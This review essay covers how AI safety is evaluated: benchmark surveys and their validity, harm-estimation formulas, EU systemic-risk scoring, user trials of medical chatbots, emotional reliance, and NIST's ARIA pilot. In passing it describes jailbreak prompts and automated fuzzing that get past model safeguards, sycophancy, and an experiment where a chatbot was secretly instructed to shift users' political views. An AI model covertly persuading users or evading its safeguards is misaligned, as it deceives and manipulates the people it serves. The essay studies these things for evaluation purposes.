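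*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) is a peer-reviewed account of the survey. The researchers searched academic databases, the websites of policy organisations and developers' own documentation, and found more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and mid-December 2023. Only four dealt with audio and none with video. Ninety-five dealt with toxic content or the misrepresentation of social groups, but nearly a quarter of those measured bias through the link between occupations and two genders, which leaves out age, religion, disability and much else.

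A list of prompts and a long study of office workers each count as one evaluation, so the percentages don't measure how much researchers learned about each layer. The survey also covered only publications in English and could not include tests that companies kept private. Still, the counting method is unlikely to explain such a lopsided split. Rauh and colleagues suggest that one reason for it is that developers publish many of their evaluations alongside new models, and those focus on capability. Another reason they suggest is that outsiders can easily send prompts to a commercial model but usually can't inspect its training data or filters.

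### What 210 benchmarks measure

A newer review by Yu and colleagues covers only benchmarks, but in much more detail. They searched a preprint library and the proceedings of conferences on machine learning, language processing and fairness. They kept papers that introduced a benchmark for preventing or reducing harm from AI, a broad definition that includes privacy and bias. They worked through the papers in batches. One author classified each benchmark, another checked the result, and they settled disagreements by discussion. They found no new patterns after 160 benchmarks, but continued to 210 to make sure.

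This stopping rule works better for finding kinds of problem than for estimating percentages, which would ideally come from a random sample. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indicative trends. Their search also required the word "benchmark", so the review can't show how much other research covers what benchmarks leave out.

They placed each benchmark in the matrix of known and unknown risks:

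| Kind of risk | Benchmarks | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | 170 | 81% | Fixed lists of prompts that have got past models' safeguards before |
| Known unknowns | 33 | 16% | GPTFuzz, which alters prompts automatically to find new ways past the safeguards |
| Unknown knowns | 5 | 2% | CARNOVEL, which treats poor performance on unfamiliar data as a safety problem |
| Unknown unknowns | 2 | 1% | LLMArena, where models interact and may show unplanned behaviour such as herding |

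The other benchmark in the bottom row is the set of machine-written questions that revealed sycophancy. It belongs there because of how researchers produced it, not because of its format, which is a fixed set of single questions.

Yu and colleagues also found that 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail results, 68% use single-turn exchanges (one question and one answer) and 89% use fixed data. At least 75 of the 210 benchmarks must therefore have all three features.

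Each feature makes a test easier to run but leaves out something that matters when people use the system. A pass/fail score gives the same weight to a clumsy answer and a fatal one. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. A single-turn test can't show whether a chatbot would have asked the man with heartburn about his arm. A fixed list can't include a concern that arises after its designers finish it. Only 34% of the papers specify which risks their benchmark does not cover, which would at least warn users about such gaps.

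### How a harm becomes a score

A proxy is a quantity measured in place of the one that matters. Yu and colleagues say that safety benchmarks have a "proxy-of-a-proxy" structure. Designers first represent an abstract harm with a set of prompts or scenarios, then reduce the model's answers to a number.

In the health chatbot example, the harm is that patients get hurt after following bad advice. The test's designers use 500 complete descriptions of illnesses to represent patients, the chatbot's reply to represent what patients do next, and a doctor's mark to represent the quality of that reply. The final score of 98% might be an accurate average of the marks, but its construct validity depends on every earlier step, and a mistake in one of those steps does not show up in the score.

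Such chains can also drift from their original purpose. Rauh and colleagues trace the history of Winogender and WinoBias, two datasets built to study how language models determine whom a pronoun refers to. Because the datasets link gender with occupation, developers began using them as general tests of social bias. Designers of tests for image generators then adopted the same narrow idea of bias, even when they wrote their tests from scratch.

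Measurement problems also occur outside safety testing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks in general, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. But safety is probably harder to measure than most abilities. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) points out that the right answer in a capability test is often easy to define, while a judgement about safety depends on values and context.

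In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much the choices along the chain affect the result. They took five benchmarks whose designers had all drawn on AI companies' usage policies, separated each into its prompts and its scoring method, and ran all 25 combinations on 13 openly available models. Each model answered each prompt once, so all five scoring methods marked the same answers.

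The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's own scoring method rated about 97% of the answers to its prompts unsafe. The other four methods rated 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same answers unsafe. The lowest figure came from JailbreakBench's method, which requires specific harmful details, while the ForbiddenQuestions method rates almost any answer as unsafe. Overall, changing the scoring method affected the results more than changing the prompts did, but this held for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the finding suggestive.

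They also checked whether different benchmarks for the same harm rank the models in the same order. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. For adult content and fraud, the average correlation was about 0.85. For hate, harassment and violence it was 0.39, for political campaigning 0.37, and for privacy 0.29. Within a single benchmark, the privacy ranking correlated with the rankings for other harms at 0.69 on average. A model's place in a privacy ranking therefore depended more on the choice of benchmark than on anything specific to privacy.

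This analysis is exploratory, and it matches harms by their labels, which may cover different things in different benchmarks. Still, it makes sense that scores are least consistent for the most sociotechnical risks, because those harms depend more on context. Instructions for fraud are much the same whoever asks for them, but whether it is harmful to reveal someone's address depends on who is asking, whose address it is and the relationship between the two people.

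### From a score to an estimate of harm

Yu and colleagues suggest connecting scores to the world by multiplying three quantities:

expected harm = benchmark failure rate × prevalence × severity

Prevalence here includes everything that determines how often a failure leads to harm in practice. Their calculation for Claude 3 Haiku used only the first two quantities and found a tenfold difference between two kinds of request with similar refusal rates. A longer example in their appendix uses all three to estimate what copyright violations might cost a chatbot company.

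The failure rate comes from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. When testers combined its copyright requests with known jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards), GPT-4 Turbo complied 0.6% of the time. Yu and colleagues imagine a platform with 1,000 daily users who each send ten messages a day, and estimate the remaining quantities from public data:

| Step | Estimate | Running total per year |
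|---|---|---|
| Messages to the platform | 10,000 a day | 3.65 million messages |
| Messages that use a jailbreak | 1% | 36,500 attempts |
| Attempts that succeed | 0.6% | 219 failures |
| Failures that lead to a lawsuit | 0.2% | 0.44 lawsuits |
| Typical damages | $31,591 | about $14,000 |

They round the result to the nearest power of ten, $10,000 a year, and stress that it is only an illustration. The 1% covers all jailbreaks, most of them unrelated to copyright, and leaves out people who ask for a copyrighted text without using a jailbreak. The 0.2% comes from comparing American copyright lawsuits with takedown notices, and that comparison may be a poor guide to what happens after a chatbot's mistake.

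The figure for damages also seems too low for calculating an expected cost, which should use the ordinary average. The figure is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to the few enormous awards. If the awards are roughly log-normal, their ordinary average is about 13 times higher, which raises the expected cost to around $180,000 a year for the same benchmark score. The method is still useful, because a rough estimate with visible assumptions is easier to correct than a failure rate that readers have to interpret for themselves.

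By the same reasoning, two models with identical scores can differ in how much harm they might cause. Yu and colleagues tested how chatbots answer American teenagers, weighting each shortfall by the severity of the problem and the estimated number of conversations about it. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused injury, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times greater for the OpenAI model. Popularity more than accounts for this difference. Yu and colleagues put ChatGPT's share of users at 59% and Claude's at 3%, a gap of about twentyfold, so their figures imply that the OpenAI model's answers fell short by about a third less per conversation. The estimated burden would therefore have risen if all its users had moved to Claude. This estimate is useful for deciding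 where an improvement would help the most people, but it would mislead a parent choosing between the two chatbots.

### Benchmarks for systemic risk in EU law

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" as the Act defines it. The Act's code of practice names four risks that these companies must always assess: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Regulators need a way to decide which models these duties cover, and benchmarks are an obvious candidate.

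*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends using capability benchmarks to identify the most powerful models and safety benchmarks to look directly for harmful tendencies. It recommends both because a model some way behind the frontier might still be unusually willing to help with a cyberattack.

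Vanschoren suggests testing in two tiers to limit costs. Every general-purpose model would get a cheap test of its general abilities, with some checks for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that exceeded a certain level of capability, showed warning signs or were meant for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis would need the expensive tests for particular dangers.

Vanschoren reports that benchmarks for cyberattacks are fairly mature, but those for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. In MakeMePay, one of the manipulation tests, an AI system tries to persuade another AI system, rather than a person, to hand over money. Vanschoren also warns that developers can game benchmarks, and that fixed tests go out of date and may miss unforeseen interactions. Vanschoren therefore recommends regular updates, red teaming and monitoring after release.

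*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced the Systemic Risk Index, which is close to a public scoreboard for the four risks. The index draws on 1,188 items from 19 existing benchmarks to grade 18 models. Because models may have seen published test items during training, the grades exclude the original wording and use only reworded or reframed versions, along with scenarios that place the request in an imaginary workplace with its own documents and history.

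Visitors can choose between a model's average score and a worst-case score, which counts only its lowest result on each item. Google's Gemma 4 31B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct have almost the same average, about 72 out of 100, but Gemma's worst-case score is 50 and Llama's is 36. Across all 18 models, the worst-case score is between 14 and 37 points lower than the model's average.

Some of that drop occurs because a model has more chances to fail when it faces several versions of each item. If a model failed at random on 10% of attempts and faced five versions of each item, it would fail at least once on 41% of the items, even if no version was harder than another. The better models drop by less than this calculation would predict, so their failures probably cluster on certain items. Researchers can examine those items to look for the cause.

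Visitors can also decide how much a model's capability should count against it. With a safety score *s*, a capability score *c* and a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the index calculates

overall score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

In an invented example, a powerful model has a safety score of 88 and a capability score of 70, while a weak one scores 60 and 20. The powerful model leads by 88 to 60 when the weight *w* is zero, but trails by 51 to 69 when *w* is one half. No experiment could determine the right weight, because it depends on how much one fears a well-behaved but powerful model, so it is good that the index lets visitors change it.

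Emmerson and colleagues acknowledge that experts may reasonably disagree about which benchmarks are evidence for which legal category, that coverage is uneven, and that invented scenarios can't reproduce the full range of real use. Manipulation proved especially hard to test. A human checker judged that 83% of a sample of altered items still tested the original harm, but the share was 67% for manipulation items and half for manipulation items that had only been paraphrased. In a survey of 21 visitors, 20 agreed that they understood what the score represented, but only 10 agreed that they understood what it did not represent.

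Most of the risks in the index are systemic only in the EU sense. Emmerson and colleagues tested one model at a time, in conversations with no real users. Their results may help a regulator compare how readily models assist an attacker, but they don't show whether 1,000 clinics would make the same mistake on the same day.

### The case for benchmarks and how to repair them

Despite these problems, benchmarks have advantages that few other methods share. A developer can run one in hours for little money, repeat it after every change to a model, and do so before the public is exposed to a fault. Other researchers can rerun the test and dispute the result. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), which presents an industry-backed benchmark, argues that good benchmarks also drive research by letting people track progress, but it acknowledges criticism that some benchmarks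 do not closely resemble real-world data.

Benchmarks are also fairly good at identifying the safest and least safe models. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment, Google's Gemma 2 was among the three safest of the 13 models in every comparison of rankings, and two models that other developers had altered to stop them refusing requests were always among the four least safe. The order was much less stable in the middle, where one model adapted for finance moved by nine places. A buyer could reasonably use a benchmark to rule out a very unsafe model, but a small difference between two decent models is weak evidence that one is safer.

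Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations for better benchmarks. Several concern measurement: defining the harm, justifying the severity scale, reporting uncertainty, and recording the exact versions of models and scoring methods. Khan and Hadfield-Menell add that developers should publish the full scoring method and check automatic graders against answers from current models. These changes would make scores easier to trust and compare, but the benchmarks would still test only the model.

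Yu and colleagues suggest adding safety margins to benchmark results, as engineers do, and treating the measured failure rate as a lower limit on the risk in use. This proposal needs more caution, because their own copyright example contradicts it. The model failed on 0.6% of jailbreak attempts, but such attempts made up only 1% of messages, so the estimated failure rate in use was 0.006%. A benchmark can overstate the everyday failure rate if it consists mostly of attacks, or understate it if most of its questions are easy.

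The recommendations help most with sociotechnical risks. Test designers could draw prompts from real conversations, weight them by how often people send them, and test longer exchanges. A longer exchange might show that a health chatbot never asks about other symptoms. Researchers would still have to study real patients to learn how they would answer and whether they would see a doctor afterwards.

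The gain is smaller for systemic risks. Weighting failure rates by real use helps only where the total harm is the sum of individual harms, and tests with several models, like LLMArena, can show some of the ways AI systems influence each other. Neither approach shows how hospitals, banks or labour markets would respond. Yu and colleagues accept that this requires a broader assessment of AI together with its surroundings.

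Three of Yu and colleagues' recommendations concern unknown risks. Borrowing known problems from machine-learning research would bring more unknown knowns into safety testing. To find risks nobody has identified, they recommend open-ended searches and involving the people a system affects, who may notice harms its designers would not have imagined. Once someone finds a new fault, a benchmark is a good way to check whether the next model shares it.

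## Controlled experiments with users

Experiments can show whether patients give a chatbot the information it needs, and what they do with its advice. Researchers recruit people, randomly assign each person to a system, give everyone the same kind of task and compare the results. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average at the start, so a clear difference at the end is probably due to the chatbot.

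### Medical advice from three chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) describes an experiment much like the example of the man with the aching arm. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

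The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups consulted a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most people meant an internet search or their own knowledge. Participants imagined themselves as the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind.

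The models did very well when they received the full scenarios directly, but much of that knowledge did not reach the participants' answers:

| Stage | Share that included a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 66–73%, depending on the model |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were about 1.8 times those of the chatbot users. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. Participants chose correctly about 43% of the time, compared with 56.3% for the models alone.

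Some of the loss occurred because participants left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. All the participants had a written description of their symptoms to consult. A real patient has no such list and may not know that an aching arm matters.

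More of the loss came afterwards, when participants had to decide which suggestions to believe. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions. The advice was also inconsistent. Two participants described the same kind of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

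Ordinary benchmarks did not predict these problems. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

The participants were not ill, though, and earned only £2.25 each. Someone with a frightening headache might describe it more carefully, or might panic and stop reading. The experiment is strong evidence that a model can have medical knowledge and still fail to help its users, but it does not measure how often real patients are harmed.

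### Simulated users

A cheaper option is to have a second language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues tried this in 300 conversations with the same scenarios and chatbots. The simulated patients did better than the real participants, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right course of action 57.3% of the time.

Researchers can't simply adjust the simulated patients' scores by a fixed amount, because the scores also failed to show which scenarios people would find difficult. When the simulated patients' accuracy on the course of action was ten percentage points higher for one scenario than another, the real participants' accuracy was only two or three points higher on average. The two groups' accuracy at naming conditions was unrelated. The simulated patients' results also varied much less than real people's. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario,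 they chose the right course of action either in all ten attempts or in none.

Later work suggests why. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in much the same style as one another and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, so AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between the behavior of people and that of 24 simulated users on coding and writing tasks. It tested whether combining simulators that behave differently would narrow the gap.

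If a simulated patient readily volunteers every symptom, the test misses the main difficulty it should measure, which is that real patients may leave symptoms out. Simulations can still reveal some problems before release, because a chatbot that gives a cooperative patient bad advice will probably do no better with a confused one. Failing such a test is therefore much stronger evidence of a problem than passing it is of safety.

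### Evidence from newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and newer models have since superseded all three they tested. They expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether users would benefit. Nobody appears to have repeated the study directly with models from 2025 or 2026 and published the results, so the 34.5% figure should not be taken as an estimate for current chatbots.

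Some indirect evidence suggests that newer models still give advice too early. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested three models available in July 2026 with vague opening messages from four imaginary patients. In 9 of 12 tests, the first reply included self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. One patient thought their vomiting might be food poisoning, but they had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection. None of the first replies to this patient asked about long-term illness or medication.

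When Hua and colleagues added a short instruction telling the models to ask questions first, early self-care advice disappeared in all 12 tests. Even without the instruction, the models corrected most of the patients' dangerous plans. The demonstration was small, used scripted patients and ran each test only once, but it suggests that part of the problem may be easy to fix.

Tests without real users can also understate a chatbot's performance. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) criticise an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. The evaluators made it choose one of four lettered answers and did not let it ask questions, which is not how people use it.

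The closest recent experiment with people concerns a different task. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health App. Users of a chatbot designed to prepare them for a doctor's appointment felt ready for it more often than users of a chatbot with minimal instructions. This shows that a chatbot's design affects how prepared users feel, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and feeling prepared is only a proxy for getting better care.

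### Emotional reliance on chatbots

Some harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, could take weeks or months to appear. Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied this in a four-week randomised trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). They also analysed how people use ChatGPT in ordinary life. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) compares that analysis with the trial.

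In the trial, 981 people used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found that people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who used text. These advantages faded among people who used the chatbot longer each day.

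Heavier users were also lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the trial. But participants chose how long to use the chatbot, so this correlation doesn't show that heavier use caused these differences. Lonelier people may have chosen to use it more. Average loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

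Phang and colleagues studied ordinary use by running automated classifiers on more than three million conversations to look for emotional content, such as users seeking support. They also surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode. Emotional content was rare for most of these heavy users, but for a few it appeared in more than half of their conversations. It became more common over time for some users and less common for others. The data could not show whether the chatbot or events in users' lives had caused these changes.

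The two methods produced different results for voice chatbots. In ordinary use, most of the classifiers detected emotional content three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, text conversations were more emotional overall. This is probably because people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice, although most of the trial's participants had also never used ChatGPT's voice mode before. Someone with only the data from ordinary use might have mistaken an existing difference between users for an effect of voice.

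The analysis of ordinary use was better at finding extreme cases. The heaviest user in the trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

### Eight weeks of covert political persuasion

A company could secretly instruct its chatbot to shift the political views of millions of people. Many experiments have shown that chatbots can change people's minds in a single conversation, but the participants are usually paid to discuss the chosen topic. In ordinary use the topic might rarely come up. On the other hand, people might trust a familiar chatbot more, and the effects of its arguments might add up over time.

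Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this directly. They built a chatbot service using Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and had people use it for four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks:

- One group used an ordinary chatbot.
- Another used a chatbot with a secret instruction to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
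- The third used an ordinary chatbot, then had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The eight weeks of covert argument shifted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation shifted it by 21 points. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, which is consistent with no effect. A more sensitive three-question scale detected a small covert effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

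The effect was small partly because the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics after five weeks to create more openings.

Rarity does not explain everything. The secret instruction raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If it affected only those people, the average effect on them was

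0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

or about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is probably less persuasive than a sustained argument. People with more natural openings heard the argument more often but did not change their minds more, and weekly surveys showed no clear sign of the effect growing.

Timing may explain part of the gap, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. In their separate experiment on attitudes to social media, the effect of a directed conversation fell from 0.17 to 0.10 standard deviations in three weeks. Even after a similar decline, the open conversation would still have a much larger effect.

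This trial gives an estimate and a rough upper limit for the effect of weeks of covert persuasion under these conditions. The top of the 95% confidence interval on the three-question scale was 0.069 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Before the trial, one could reasonably have argued that the effect of covert persuasion was too slow and subtle to test.

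Velez and colleagues deliberately kept the chatbot's instruction restrained and did not train the models to be more persuasive, so a company that tried harder might have a larger effect. But a stronger push would also be easier to notice. Even with the restrained instruction, users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on issues where people have firmer views, but point out that a small shift could matter in a close election. An effect that is trivial for each user could therefore still be a systemic risk.

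### Interactive evaluations

These experiments are interactive evaluations, which study how a system and its users affect each other over several messages or sessions. Asking a volunteer to rate a single reply does not count, because neither the system nor the volunteer has a chance to adapt to the other. Proponents want more interactive evaluations for harms such as manipulation, emotional attachment and overreliance, where each reply may look harmless but the effects build up.

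To design a controlled experiment, researchers first choose a realistic situation based on what people want from the system and how they use it. They then set out how a feature of the system might lead to harm. For example, a chatbot that remembers past conversations might seem to know its user better, which might lead the user to reveal more and rely more on its advice. The researchers can then vary the memory and measure how much people reveal and which advice they accept. Depending on cost and risk, they can use live participants, existing chat records or simulated users.

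Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested a similar chain of effects at Google DeepMind. For five days, 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The chatbot remembered earlier conversations, received a summary of the user's answers to a questionnaire, or had no personal information. The researchers also tested whether participants would accept impossible uses for a household object when the AI suggested them.

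Personalisation affected how people shared information and sought advice, but repeated use accounted for most of the change in how close they felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it. A single-session test would have missed those changes. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so there was no comparison with people who did not.

If such an experiment shows that a particular behaviour harms users, developers can check new models for that behaviour with a cheap automated test. The test would have better construct validity than most safety benchmarks, because it would be based on evidence that the behaviour affects people. Researchers would still need to repeat the experiment occasionally, since users may respond differently as they get used to AI.

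### Ethical limits, rare harms and delays

Researchers cannot ethically set out to make people ill or dependent. Bean and colleagues used invented patients partly to limit the risks to participants. In a pilot for their five-day trial, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that the chatbot sometimes made conversations more emotional, so they changed its instructions to prevent this. That was the responsible choice, but it meant the main trial could not measure the effect of that behaviour.

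Phang and colleagues think users should know about experiments on their emotional well-being and choose whether to take part. But people who know they are in an experiment may behave differently, and those most at risk may not volunteer. Researchers may want to use simulated users in place of children or people in crisis, but they cannot easily check how realistic the simulations are when they cannot run the same experiment with real people.

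Controlled trials can also miss rare harms. Suppose none of the 981 people in the trial of emotional reliance had suffered some severe harm. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time, so at that rate over a million of them would be harmed. The researchers had originally recruited 2,539 people, and if those who felt worse were more likely to drop out, the results would look too favourable.

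Experiments with people also take time. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Adam Mahdi, the senior author of the medical experiment, compares testing chatbots with real users to clinical trials of new medicines. Unlike a medicine, however, a chatbot may change every few months after its trial. The medical experiment's preprint, a version released before journal publication, appeared about six months after data collection ended. The persuasion experiment's preprint took less than two months, but even a fast trial with people takes far longer than running a benchmark.

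Some findings may still hold after the models are replaced, because they concern how people behave. Patients will probably still leave out symptoms, and most conversations will probably still be unrelated to basic income. A better chatbot might ask more questions, but researchers would know to check for omitted symptoms first.

Random assignment is much less useful for systemic risks. Suppose chatbots led so many healthy people to go to hospital that everyone waited longer for treatment. An experiment that compared the waiting times of chatbot users and other patients might find no difference, because both groups would be in the same queue. To measure this effect, researchers would have to compare whole hospitals or regions.

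Experiments can occasionally reveal unknown risks, because people do things that researchers did not plan for. One participant in the medical experiment seems to have deliberately withheld information from the chatbot, then used that information to check whether the suggested conditions were correct. The researchers learned of this only because they read the conversations as well as counting the right answers.

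## Field studies in ordinary settings

A field study examines a system while people use it for real tasks in its ordinary setting. Participants in Bean and colleagues' medical experiment only imagined being ill, so their decisions did not affect anyone's health. In a working clinic, a wrong decision can leave someone untreated, and the clinician making it may have a dozen other patients waiting. Researchers can also count outcomes that matter in themselves, such as cancers that screening missed, instead of inferring them from a questionnaire.

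### NIST's ARIA pilot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops measurement methods, has tried to bring users into AI testing through a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) describe its pilot in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. NIST tested seven applications from five organisations in three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, an application discusses a series without giving away the plot. In Meal Planner, it suggests food that fits a person's diet, and in Pathfinder, it helps plan a trip.

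These harmless subjects stand in for more serious ones. According to NIST's instructions for testers (2025), a plot twist represents private or dangerous information, a dietary restriction represents risks of personalisation such as harmful bias, and a made-up landmark represents falsehoods that a model states with confidence. This makes testing safe and cheap, but it adds another proxy, since an application that protects the ending of *Friends* could still reveal someone's medical records.

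NIST tested at three levels. Model testing used a short list of fixed prompts. The Meal Planner list had eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with variations for a vegetarian, a nut allergy and coeliac disease. In red teaming, people tried to make an application break its rules, for instance by getting it to suggest a recipe with a forbidden ingredient. In field testing, people planned a meal or a trip to suit their own preferences, exchanged as many messages as they liked and then filled in a questionnaire.

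Expert annotators also read the conversations and judged, for example, whether the application had broken a rule or given out-of-date information. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, explain how NIST combined these judgements with the testers' answers in a "measurement tree", in which each score summarises the scores below it. They used answers from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, along with annotations of 196 sessions, and converted everything to a scale from 0 to 10 on which higher numbers mean more risk. For field testing of one Meal Planner application, the calculation went like this:

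1. For each question, combine the answers from all the sessions.
2. Combine the questions into one score for the annotators (3.56) and one for the testers (2.03).
3. Average these two scores to get the score for field testing (2.80).
4. Compare this with the scores for model testing and red teaming, and take the worst of the three as the overall score.

Greenberg and colleagues published trees for three applications:

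| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, because each had a different task. The scores also have no margins of error yet.

Taking the worst level is cautious, but the result can then depend on the weakest evidence. The Meal Planner's overall score came entirely from model testing, which Greenberg and colleagues note used small samples, so the field testers' opinions did not affect it. The highest of several uncertain scores also tends to be too high, because a score is more likely to be the highest if chance errors have raised it.

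Readers can use the tree to see the scores that make up the overall score. Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why the Meal Planner did so badly in model testing and so well with users. The users may have missed problems that the annotators noticed, the model may cope poorly with isolated scripted prompts, or the prompts may not resemble real use. In the tree's lower branches, annotators scored basic functionality at 9.00 for the scripted conversations and 1.88 for the field testers' conversations. Because annotators made both judgements, inattentive users can't explain that difference.

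Annotators and users can also disagree because they are judging different things. Field testers gave the TV application 0, the best possible score, for revealing spoilers. Annotators gave it 3.26 for breaking its rules, a category that also covers withholding permitted information, which a user may never notice. In one set of 741 judgements about whether an application had broken a rule, annotators could not decide in 111.

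### How close ARIA came to ordinary use

ARIA's field testing was only partly a study of ordinary use. Testers could follow their own tastes and diets, but NIST chose the tasks, and the instructions began with phrases like "Suppose you want to plan a meal". Testers then answered a questionnaire about how likely they were to cook the recommended meal. A study of ordinary use would have recorded whether they cooked it and whether it made anyone ill.

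The pilot also had only 19 field testers, whereas NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024) had said that field testing might involve several thousand people over multiple sessions. This made the pilot closer to a small interactive evaluation of the kind described in the previous section. It is better evidence of NIST's ability to combine different sorts of judgement than of any application's risks.

ARIA can catch some unexpected harms, because its questionnaire asked red teamers whether they had produced harmful results outside the scenario, and what these were. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, said that human testers can reveal effects "not known ahead of time". This seems right, although people who spend an hour testing a chatbot on television plots are unlikely to discover how one might cause harm in a hospital.

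In September 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an evaluation in this style. NIST had already asked for comments on TEVV-Athlon, a draft method that, according to UMBC (2026), helps organisations design tests around the risks and aims of their own systems. Guidance like this could move testing closer to ordinary use if organisations such as hospitals and travel companies study the real tasks of their staff and customers instead of writing new scenarios.

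### Cancers between screenings

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening is a good model for a field study. The AI read X-ray images instead of writing text, and was used within an existing screening programme. Under the standard procedure, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, the system sorted scans by whether they needed one reader or two, and helped the readers detect cancers.

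Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to one procedure or the other between April 2021 and December 2022. The main results were:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
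| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening with AI detected a larger share of cancers without raising more false alarms. But some cancers grow so slowly that finding them early does little good. The last row is closer to what patients care about because it counts "interval cancers", which screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last round.

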